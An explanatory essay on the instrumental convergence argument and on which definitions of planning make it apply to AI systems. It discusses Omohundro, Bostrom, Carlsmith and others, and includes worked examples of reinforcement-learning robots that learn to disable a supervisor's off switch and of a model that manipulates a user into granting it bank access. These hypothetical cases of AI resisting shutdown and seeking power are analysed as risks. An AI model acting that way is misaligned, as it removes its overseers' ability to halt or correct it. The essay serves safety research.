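# What counts as planning in pursuit of an objective, and when the instrumental convergence argument applies to an AI system

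## The instrumental convergence argument and where planning enters it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final objectives will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. In AI safety, it is the usual reason for expecting that an advanced AI system with a harmless-sounding objective might resist shutdown or take resources that people need, even though nobody built it to do either. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave the argument its standard form. Many later arguments that AI could escape human control rely on it.

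Both described systems that work out what their actions would lead to and choose accordingly, which is planning in the ordinary sense. But writers on AI apply the word to very different things, from explicit search through possible futures to skilled behaviour with no look-ahead, and whether the argument applies to a given system depends on which of these the argument requires.

An objective is the criterion by which a system ranks outcomes or actions when it chooses. A chess program, for example, ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The chess program's policy maps the position on the board to a move. A world model is whatever the system uses to predict the results of its actions. The chess program can use the rules of chess, for example, to compute the position after each move. Power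 is whatever helps an agent achieve a wide range of objectives in its environment. In chess, a queen is a form of power because it helps a player who wants to win, force a draw or save a threatened pawn. Outside chess, the usual examples are money, computing capacity and freedom from shutdown.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent values

In a paper published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The main example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it gives a very low rating to any action that would let this happen and will act to prevent it. It will also try to copy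 itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, regardless of whether its architecture is a neural network or a theorem prover.

Several of the drives arise from self-modification. A system that can rewrite its own software benefits from an improvement for as long as it runs, but accidentally altering its goals would undermine everything it did afterwards. It therefore has reason to model itself carefully, make its goals explicit and protect them. Omohundro expects it to express them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. He cites a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it does not behave as if it maximised the expected value of some such function. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago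 and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles without gaining anything. Further drives are self-protection and the acquisition of space, time, free energy and matter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later gave the simplest version of the argument about resources. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a rational system will develop subgoals concerned with resources.

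In his talk, Omohundro applies the step about guarding goals to a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". The chess robot seems to need the same ability, since to resist the off switch for the stated reason, it has to connect the switch with the games it would not play. The claim about "any design" therefore covers only designs that can do this.

Bostrom put the claim more cautiously. Certain instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and this makes many intelligent agents likely to pursue them. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so that a very capable machine might care about nothing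 except the number of grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom's list of convergent values has become the usual one:

- Self-preservation: an agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals: an agent that stops caring about a goal stops working for it.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information tend to improve decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
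- Technological perfection: more efficient technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing capacity go into almost any project.

Filing a tax return is an everyday example of a convergent instrumental goal. People file whether they live for their children, their garden or their political party, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of all of these. They don't need to feel an urge to file, which is why Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for such goals.

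Bostrom also gave exceptions to the list. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has permanently attached itself to a rock. An agent without efficient technology may use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them, and one that arrives after its rivals may find no resources left. Still, a modest goal may not prevent an agent from seeking ever more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and maximises the expected value of its actions could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck its count, as long as doing so doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about.

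Bostrom's thesis infers what agents will do from which means are useful to them, an inference that Thorstad (2026) disputes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Usefulness alone doesn't support the inference, because a thing may not pursue what would benefit it. Rain would benefit a potted fern, for example, but the fern doesn't try to reach the garden. Planning enters the argument through intelligence, which Bostrom takes to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On his account, the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it and to act on them.

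### The argument in numbered premises

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom set the argument out in steps. The following is a reconstruction:

1. The system selects actions for their predicted consequences.
2. Its predictions cover ways of gaining power or avoiding shutdown.
3. Its objective concerns outcomes that power would help bring about.
4. The gain from seeking power outweighs the costs and the system's other motives.
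5. So the system seeks power.

The closest version in the literature is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021). According to Carlsmith, one should expect a system to seek power by default in a given circumstance if it would be planning there in pursuit of problematic objectives, if power would promote those objectives, and if the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this. This version does not state premise 4 separately, so the premise has to be implied by the words "by default" and a broad reading of "objectives". Carlsmith tried to define planning so that predictions of this form would be valid, and warned that looser definitions might not support them.

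Each premise describes a single system, and the convergence comes from premise 3. A machine that computes digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips have unrelated objectives, but more energy and hardware would help both. If power helped with only a few unusual objectives, all four premises might still be true of a particular machine, but we would have no reason to expect the same behaviour from machines in general.

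Premise 2 needs a fairly demanding reading. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and plans, against its designers' intentions, to supply only one of two towns. Its world model may be good enough to predict that extra computers would help, but the system may still never consider hacking into any when it searches for plans. The conclusion follows only if the system actually weighs such options when it chooses. Carlsmith allows that training could produce the narrower kind of search but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to repeatedly pass over something useful that its own model represents.

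### A thermostat, a chess program and a company director

A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room drops below a set temperature and off when the room has warmed up. It could loosely be said to have the objective of keeping the room at twenty degrees. A secure electricity supply would help achieve that objective, and the thermostat has no other objective that would conflict with securing one. But it doesn't select actions for their predicted consequences, because the current temperature alone controls the switch.

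Strictly, the thermostat also fails premise 2, because it makes no predictions, including about losing its power supply. Adding a small computer that accurately forecasts blackouts but isn't connected to the switch would isolate premise 1, because the device would then contain the relevant predictions without acting on them. A backup battery would not change the verdict either. It would keep the thermostat running through a blackout, but the engineer who installed it, not the thermostat, would have foreseen the need for it.

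An ordinary chess program clearly satisfies premise 1. It works through possible moves and replies, rates the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best prospects. The whole argument holds within the game, where the program will go to some trouble to win a queen because a queen helps with nearly everything that might follow. But its world model covers only the board. Nothing in its search represents someone unplugging the computer, so premise 2 fails for shutdown and for every other kind of power in the outside world. Carlsmith similarly concludes that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does plan, but only with a model of the board.

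This is consistent with Omohundro's chess robot example, although critics have taken it as a contradiction. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space. That is right about ordinary chess programs, and it also bears on premise 3. A program must stay switched on to win a real game, but staying on does nothing to promote winning if "winning" refers only to a pattern inside the search. Omohundro's robot has an objective that concerns games it will actually play in the future, and a model in which losing electricity prevents them. The objection doesn't apply to a chess program with both of these features, and the example depends on them far more than on chess.

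The director of a manufacturing company makes plans, understands what money, staff and influence would make possible, and has aims for the firm that all of these would serve. Premises 1 to 3 therefore hold. Yet most directors do not raid the pension fund or bribe the regulator, and fear of prison is only part of the reason. Thorstad gives the example of a bank robbery. Money would serve many of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person would rob a bank if escape were certain, because most people also value the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same objection to the argument in general, saying that it tends to assume an agent with one overriding goal, while humans have many and must compromise among them.

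Premise 4 can also be true of some kinds of power but not others. The director who would never touch the pension fund would gladly accept a larger budget and a longer contract. So an argument which concludes only that a system seeks power doesn't establish how much power it seeks or by what means. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the case of self-preservation, where strong further premises are needed to get from the claim that survival is useful to the conclusion that shutdown will fail catastrophically.

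But the director's restraint depends partly on circumstances. Carlsmith observes that most people don't devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort would return too little for them, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws that others enforce. A system far more capable than those around it could gain power with less effort and risk. Human behavior is therefore a poor guide to how such a system would behave, except to the extent that people's restraint comes from values the system shares.

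Premise 4 would still be disputed even if everyone agreed on what planning is. Disagreement about what counts as planning mostly concerns premises 1 to 3: whether a learned habit can count as selecting actions for their predicted consequences, how much of the world the predictions must cover, and whether the objective is about the world at all or only the immediate task.

Some writers deny that the argument needs premise 1. One way to drop it is to argue that the danger lies in plans themselves, because most plans for achieving something extremely hard would do great harm, whatever system carried them out. The AI researcher Alexander Turner replies, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, that reality determines which outcomes are achievable, but some process still has to choose among the plans that achieve them. He argues that an honest system with a safety filter will choose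 differently from one that selects only for success.

Carlsmith sketches another version of the argument, which doesn't require planning. Suppose that a system brings about outcomes of a certain type in a wide range of complex circumstances, by whatever internal means. If this behaviour carries over to a new circumstance in which power would promote the same outcomes, one should expect the system to seek power there. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger if the system plans. Without planning, there would be less reason to expect power-seeking in the new circumstance if developers had trained the system to produce those outcomes without visible power-seeking.

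## Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning

Carlsmith's main version of the argument is about systems that engage in what he calls agentic planning. A system does this if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", relying on models of the world. He sees little difference between this and agency. He stresses planning because people use the word "trying" loosely. They might say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but would hardly say that it is planning to.

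Carlsmith's main example is a kind of human thinking, such as working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then making the trip. The traveller has a model of which actions cause which outcomes, and uses it to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. The criteria can be complicated. A traveller who wants to arrive by noon, spend little and avoid changing planes in winter will book the flight they expect to offer the best mix of these. Some algorithms do this in explicit steps. They generate possible sequences of actions and score the results, or start from a desired end state and work backwards to a first move.

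Researchers dispute whether human brains work like this, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the question. His definition only requires that people do something "close enough" to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, as if their brains worked this way. He applies the same standard to machines. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, called this "a very broad definition" that doesn't require a literal planning algorithm.

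Carlsmith lists many things that a planner does not need:

- An explicit objective function. Nothing inside the system has to store a formula that scores outcomes.
- Expected-utility maximisation. The system need not multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total.
- Simple, long-term or unchanging objectives. A system that plans only after someone gives it a task, and has no objectives between tasks, still counts.
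- Plans about the external world. A system could instead plan how to divide its own computing time among the parts of a problem.
- The ability to modify itself or to go on learning, although several of Omohundro's drives depend on self-modification.
- Any particular range of actions. A system that can only answer questions can qualify.

A planner doesn't have to plan on every occasion, or in a way that outsiders can easily detect. It can also consist of parts that don't plan. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. No single program is trying to raise the company's earnings, but the combination plans to do so.

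This definition is so broad that meeting it can establish only premise 1 of the argument, that the system selects actions for their predicted consequences. A program that plans how to use its next second of computing time may meet the definition, but money and influence would not help it.

### Which systems qualify

By Carlsmith's standard, agentic planners include MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to plan its moves. AlphaGo also qualifies, as do various self-driving cars, as far as he understood them. Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random do not.

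A forest fire tends to bring about the same type of outcome from many different starting points, so the AI researcher Katja Grace often uses fires as examples of things that meet many proposed definitions of agency without being agents. The "close enough" standard still excludes fires, because treating a fire as a planner leads to wrong predictions. If its objective were to burn the whole forest, we would expect it to hold back some fuel beside a firebreak until the wind was strong enough to carry embers across, but real fires burn whatever is dry and within reach.

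Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar and GPT-3 count as agentic planners. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long periods, but he was unsure whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict human-written text, might plan in some way as it generates its output, but the output would not necessarily show this. A system does not qualify just by generating plans, for example by continuing a prompt that announces an excellent business plan. It would have to generate them in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives.

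These verdicts are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural reading of "close enough". If known behaviour that looked planned were sufficient, AlphaStar would presumably pass. Carlsmith wants to know what process produces the play, and he is wary of inferring it from the difficulty of the task. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given job. Inferring a process from a task might also lead one to credit squirrels with elaborate plans for the winter because they bury nuts. Yet he also holds that any difference between really planning and merely behaving like a planner is, by hypothesis, irrelevant to prediction, which raises the question of why the process should matter.

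It matters because the predictions have to cover circumstances that nobody has observed yet. Suppose two delivery robots serve the same ten addresses. One searches a map for the shortest route, and the other looks up each address in a list of routes that an engineer worked out last year. They drive identically for months. Then a bridge closes, and both robots receive notice of the closure. The first takes another route, and the second drives up to the barrier. Before the closure, treating either robot as a planner would have given the right predictions, and someone watching only their driving would have had no reason to distinguish them.

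The convergence argument concerns what a system will do when it first meets an opportunity, such as an unguarded route to more computing power. For the argument to apply, the system has to resemble a planner in those circumstances, and resemblance on familiar tasks is only evidence that it does. This makes the standard much more demanding than it sounds, and harder to apply. The standard also has no sharp boundary, because Carlsmith accepts that similarity to his model case comes in degrees and along several dimensions, including how flexible the plans are. He does not think a system fails the standard merely because its thinking consists of simple rules. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex and not a plan, but all complex thinking, including planning a trip, ultimately consists of many steps that are each no cleverer than that.

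### Strategic awareness

For premise 2, which concerns predictions about power, Carlsmith adds the condition of strategic awareness. A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping various forms of power over people and the real world. Roughly, the system could use these models to predict, about as well as a person could, what extra computing power would do for it or what would happen if it resisted being switched off.

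AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. MuZero learns its own model, but it also lacks strategic awareness because that model still covers only a game. Carlsmith also excluded self-driving cars, though he hadn't investigated them closely. As he understood it, they combined long-range route planning, based on a fairly limited model of the world, with short-term predictions of what other road users would do. Neither would contain much information about the benefits of owning more computers.

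A language model might have detailed knowledge of how money and institutions work, but Carlsmith would not call it strategically aware unless it used that knowledge to make its plans.

Since strategic awareness comes in degrees, a system can have it for one kind of power and lack it for another. For example, a trading program's model might cover what it could do with more capital but contain nothing about the people who run it. The convergence argument might give us reason to expect the program to accumulate capital, but it would give us no reason to expect it to resist shutdown, even though shutdown would end its trading.

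### Whether the definition makes the conclusion trivial

Carlsmith says he chose his definitions to pick out the kind of thinking that makes arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to a system's behaviour. He tried to define planning so that his predictions of power-seeking would be valid. But he also says that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one, which may be inconsistent with defining planning this way.

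On one reading of "close enough", a system counts as a planner only if it behaves as a planner would in every respect, including by seeking power whenever its models show that power would serve its objectives. A system that passed up such power would then not be a planner, so no observation could count against the hypothesis.

Seeking power cannot be part of Carlsmith's test for planning, because he describes an electrical grid system that plans strategically but never considers seeking power. Classifying that system as a planner must rest on other evidence, such as its rerouting electricity when a line fails and changing its behaviour when the demand for electricity shifts. If a system passes tests like these, the prediction that it would also seek power is an extrapolation and could be false.

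We need the same care with objectives. When a system passes up an obvious chance to gain power, a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that power didn't serve its objectives, and sometimes this will be right. Carlsmith notes that a tendency to rule out certain plans may be best understood as part of what a system values, though he thinks the line between this and overlooking the plans is blurry. But if we identify a system's objectives only after seeing whether it seeks power, then once again no evidence can count against the hypothesis.

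A better reason for thinking that the thesis has content is that plans involving money or computing power rank highly by very different criteria because of what the world is like. This does not follow from the nearly trivial point that a planner chooses the plan its criteria rank highest among those it considers. Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of the objects. The hiders used blocks to shut the seekers out, the seekers used a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock up the ramp first. Neither team could have learned this in a room with nothing to move. Since Carlsmith was unsure how much planning to attribute to the players,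 the experiment is better evidence that the same resources can serve opposed objectives than that planners will seek them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly assumes little about an agent's rationality and relies mostly on facts about which means are useful. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's final goals can still make non-trivial predictions about its instrumental goals if they can predict that it will be minimally rational about means.

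Thorstad finds a gap in Bostrom's thesis between what would be useful to a system and what the system will pursue. Carlsmith's definition partly closes this gap by stipulation, because a planner acts on what its model shows to be useful. But a planner can also have other objectives that weigh against seeking power, so some of the gap remains.

The hypothesis therefore has content, but the more the definition implies about planners, the more evidence we need before calling a particular AI system a planner. Carlsmith worries that people will switch between a weaker and a stronger concept of planning within a single argument. They might see that a language model writes sensible to-do lists, infer that it plans, and then draw a conclusion that holds only for systems whose behaviour depends on predicted consequences.

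### Being able to plan and actually planning

Carlsmith later took the notion apart. In the post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), and again in a revised essay of 2025, Carlsmith set out four conditions on a system's agency. In the essay he also conceded that some of his earlier work had left the idea of instrumental convergence too amorphous. The conditions are:

1. Planning capability: the system can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
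2. Planning-driven behaviour: a process of this kind actually produces the behaviour in question.
3. Execution coherence: the system's later behaviour is consistent enough for it to carry out the plan that it chose.
4. Consideration of power-seeking options: the search includes at least one plan that involves seeking power in a problematic way.

He puts what the system cares about, and whether its incentives favour seeking power overall, under separate headings.

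The difference between the first two conditions matters most for language models. Suppose a user asks a model for a plan to open a bakery, and the reply recommends renting a corner shop, borrowing for a second oven, building up six months' cash and eventually buying out the café across the road. This is competent advice, and some of it is about acquiring resources. But the model may just have produced the text a good consultant would be likely to write. In that case the reply did not result from the model's own planning, because the model did not predict what would happen after the user read it, or choose it over other replies for its consequences.

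Suppose instead that the model predicts that the user will follow its advice, and that suggesting the bakery automate its accounts will give the model access to the bakery's bank account, which will serve some objective of its own. It compares this outcome with what other replies would lead to and writes the reply with the best results. This would be planning-driven behaviour. The two replies could be identical apart from the line about the accounts.

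The model in the first case may still be able to plan. If later given a web browser and asked for the cheapest train to Leeds, it might choose a booking by comparing the likely results of several. So we can't infer from its ability to plan that premise 1 holds for the bakery reply. Carlsmith points out that people, too, can plan but often act without planning.

A system can make plans but lack the coherence to carry them out, just as people resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't go. A system that keeps abandoning its plans for other priorities would have trouble with a scheme that takes weeks, although it might still manage one that takes a single step, such as copying a file to another machine.

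The fourth condition generalizes the electrical grid example, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system can fail to meet it. A person fetching someone a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if it came up. By contrast, a sociopath without any guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though the robbery would be profitable by the sociopath's own standards. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second kind of omission, because our safety would then depend on a very capable system continuing to make a mistake.

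The two can also be connected. In his earlier report, Carlsmith discusses researcher Ben Garfinkel's suggestion that people rarely consider murder, perhaps because their upbringing discouraged it. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves people's objectives anyway, and that he would expect them to consider it more often in violent and lawless places where it did. If AI systems are similar, a system that never considers seeking power while power is hard to get might start to when it becomes easy.

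When the 2025 essay appeared, Carlsmith thought existing AI agents already met the first three conditions, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to tell whether their searches included power-seeking options. He expected developers to keep building systems that meet the first three conditions, because an assistant that can complete a week-long coding project has to make plans, act on them and stick to them.

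The newer scheme also makes the earlier worry about triviality easier to handle. It is almost true by definition that a system will seek power if it considers a power-seeking plan, chooses by its criteria, ranks that plan above every alternative and carries out what it chooses. But whether a given system meets these conditions is an empirical question, and researchers can investigate each condition separately. Developers might also be able to intervene on just one, for example by filtering which plans a system considers.

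### Three other definitions

Other researchers have drawn the boundary differently. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms are one kind of optimiser. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not the results it brings about. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this a very mechanistic way of defining optimisation.

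Carlsmith was responding partly to this definition when he wrote that planners don't need an explicit objective function. But Hubinger and colleagues also count the learning algorithms that train neural networks as optimisers, because these algorithms search for network settings that perform well. Such an algorithm need not model how actions affect the world, so it would not obviously be a planner in Carlsmith's sense.

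In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a policy as "planning towards internally-represented goals" if it "consistently selects behaviors ..." outcomes it favours. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that chooses actions using three learned models. The first estimates the current state from past observations and actions. PlaNet then generates many possible sequences of actions, and the second model predicts where each would lead. The third, a reward model, estimates the total reward for each sequence, and PlaNet uses these estimates to refine its choice. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. If it has learned the wrong ones, improving the predictions can make things worse, because PlaNet will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

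*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) has the loosest usage of "planning". It says a policy can plan explicitly, by considering different paths before acting, or rely on learned behaviours that perform "a form of implicit planning". A chess program that searches a tree of possible moves plans explicitly. The paper's example of implicit planning is a neural network that instantly proposes a move when given a chess position.

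All four definitions include the program that searches a tree of moves. They come apart on the network:

| Definition | What it requires | The network that instantly proposes a move |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Explicit look-ahead, or learned behaviour that does a similar job | Plans implicitly |
| Carlsmith | Choosing actions by a causal model, or something predictively close to this | Probably left open, like AlphaStar |
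| Ngo and colleagues | Consistently choosing behaviour by predicting its outcomes | Plans only if it makes such predictions internally |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Internal search scored by an explicitly represented objective | Not an optimiser unless it runs such a search internally |

Suppose the network has merely learned which moves tend to be good in which kinds of position. It will often go after the opponent's queen, which will look like seeking power on the board, because training favoured such moves. This gives us no reason to expect it to pursue a form of power that training never favoured, so implicit planning in this sense is too weak to establish premise 1. If the network does predict the results of its moves internally, premise 1 may hold, but then the argument is supported by those predictions rather than by how well the network plays.

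Requiring an explicit objective seems too strong for the same purpose. A network could select actions for their predicted consequences even if its criteria were spread across many components rather than stored as a score in one of them. The convergence argument would apply to it just as well. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

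Ngo and colleagues' definition comes closest to premise 1, but it includes the word "consistently". A language model that chose its words for their predicted consequences in one conversation out of a thousand would not meet that definition. It would still meet Carlsmith's condition of planning-driven behaviour in that conversation, and one such conversation might be enough if it gave the model access to something important.

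## Planning and learned habit

A chess network acts from something like habit when it instantly proposes a move because similar moves tended to win in training. Habit and planning can produce identical behaviour for a long time, as they did in the two delivery robots before the bridge closed. The difference matters for premise 1, that the system selects actions for their predicted consequences, because developers train many AI systems by trial and error. Such training can teach a system to take a resource or disable an off switch even if nothing in it represents what the resource or switch does.

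### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. A model-based method has a model that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and action. It can plan by using the model to compare possible futures. A model-free method has no such model and relies on the rewards that followed its past actions.

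The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. In its simplest form, it keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, where a state is a situation that the system can tell apart from others. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward the system will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step, the method corrects the entry for the action just taken:

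Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- r is the reward that the step brought.
- s′ is the state that the step led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action available there, whether or not the system goes on to take that action.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- The whole bracket is the error: the new estimate, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), minus the old one.
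- α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the method corrects each time.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for handing over a parcel, with α at 0.1, γ at 0.9 and every entry starting at zero. The first delivery raises the entry for handing over the parcel at the customer's door from 0 to 0.1. On the next run, the last step to the door earns no reward, but it leads to a state whose best entry is now 0.1, so the entry for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Over many runs, value spreads back from the door to the start. If the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the entries converge on the correct values. The robot can then act as well as possible just by picking the action with the highest entry in its current state.

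Each entry in such a table is a prediction of a sort, since it estimates future reward, so on a very literal reading the robot satisfies premise 1. But an entry gives only an amount of reward, not what will happen on the way to it, so the robot can't satisfy premise 2, which requires predictions about power or shutdown. The amounts also depend on the rewards the robot received in training. A planner with a new objective can score the same predicted futures differently, whereas the robot would have to learn new entries.

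### The devaluation test

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed action and habit. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of how the action relates to its outcome and if the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit comes from past reward and can continue after the animal has stopped wanting the outcome. Habits are fast and need little computation, but they adapt poorly when circumstances change.

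Experimenters tell planning from habit by changing the value of the outcome after training and checking whether behaviour changes at once. In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. The next day they put the lever back but disconnected it from the dispenser. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although none of them had ever felt sick after pressing a lever. They seem to have combined two facts they had learned separately: that the lever brings pellets, and that the pellets bring nausea.

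Disconnecting the lever was essential because, if pressing it had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned from the unpleasant result, and even a pure habit would have faded. The review *Investigating habits* explains that a reflex with no representation of the outcome should not respond to a change in the outcome's value. Adams later found this pattern in rats with a lot of practice. When the pellets lost their value, rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing about as much as before, while rats that had made 100 cut back sharply.

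A second test breaks the link between action and outcome. If pellets become equally available whether or not the rat presses the lever, a goal-directed rat will press less. Dolan and Dayan also describe evidence that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, form habits unusually early, while rats with damage to another part stay goal-directed even after long training. This suggests that the distinction is between processes that produce behaviour, not just between ways of describing it.

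Dolan and Dayan associate goal-directed action with model-based control and habit with model-free control, though they think these are probably two ends of a spectrum. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested the connection in people and found that those who learned in a more model-based way were less prone to habits on the devaluation test.

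With people, experimenters can use words instead of drugs. As *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes, they can tell participants that an outcome is no longer desirable, for example because a currency has lost its value. They could do the same with any machine that accepts messages, but the result can lead them to mistake habit for planning, or the reverse.

A system may fail the test without acting from habit. In one well-known experiment, people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had practised for one day pressed less. Three later studies could not reproduce the effect of longer practice. In two of them, most people in both groups kept pressing, and the researchers concluded that habits can form in a day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026)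 suggests instead that many participants may still have wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. It reports a version with 107 students in which the devalued outcome cost participants money. Three days of practice again made no difference, but most people responded to the devaluation. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. A machine that keeps heading for a switch after someone tells it the switch no longer works might similarly have misunderstood the message, or might want something else from the switch.

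A system may also pass the test without planning. If training included many days with a message that a switch was dead, a model-free learner could acquire separate table entries for those days and change its behaviour as soon as the message arrived. The test is therefore informative only when training didn't prepare the system for that kind of news.

### A delivery robot and an off switch

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, and each step it takes multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9. The direct route takes four steps, but it runs through a corridor where a supervisor halts the robot half the time, which ends the run with no reward. This route is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33. The robot can instead go first past a switch that disables the halting. This route takes six steps, but the parcel always arrives, so it is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

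A planner whose model includes the supervisor and the switch can make this comparison before its first run, and it will take the detour even if it doesn't dislike being halted.

A Q-learning robot learns to do the same in a different way. At first it moves more or less at random, and on some runs it happens to press the switch. Because it can see whether the switch is on or off, its table has separate entries for the two cases. With the halting active, a step into the corridor leads to nothing half the time and otherwise to a position worth 0.81, so the entry for that step settles at 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.36. With the halting disabled, the entry for the same step settles at about 0.73. Further updates carry these differences back to the start, where the entry for heading to the switch ends up at 0.53 and the one for the direct route at 0.33. The robot now presses the switch on every run, although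 nothing in its table represents a supervisor, a halt or the effect of the switch.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes the same development in a simulated grid, where an agent earns reward for staying in a blue cell. If a big red button interrupts the agent during training, the agent eventually learns by trial and error to walk to the button, disable it and return. Learning this takes substantially longer if the button is farther away, because the agent has to find the solution by chance, which a planner with a good map would not have to do.

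So a system can learn to use a convergent means without planning. A second robot that was rewarded for collecting rubbish beyond the same corridor would learn to press the same switch, even though its objective is unrelated. If the instrumental convergence argument concerned only what systems do in situations they have met many times in training, it would also apply to systems that do not plan.

Both robots are now told that the switch no longer works. It still clicks when pressed, but the supervisor can halt the robot anyway, so the detour is worth only 0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.27. The planner changes one fact in its model, recalculates and takes the direct route. The other robot keeps making the detour because no entry in its table corresponds to the message. If it continues to learn, with a learning rate of 0.1, it will typically need around fifty more runs to change its route, because the lower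 value has to spread back from the corridor to the start and each run corrects each entry by only a tenth of the error.

Strictly, this tests whether the robots know what the switch does, which is Dolan and Dayan's first criterion. To test the second, we could tell both robots that deliveries no longer earn anything. The planner would have no reason to set out, but the other robot would still go to the switch, press it and carry the parcel to the door.

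Next, someone leaves a device near the start that blocks the supervisor's signal. The trip takes five steps if the robot fetches the device, so using it is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, more than any other option. Both robots receive a description of the device. If the planner's search covers such plans, it can work out that the device is useful and fetch it on the next run. The other robot has no learned entries for the device, so it would have to discover its use by accident and then repeat the experience many times.

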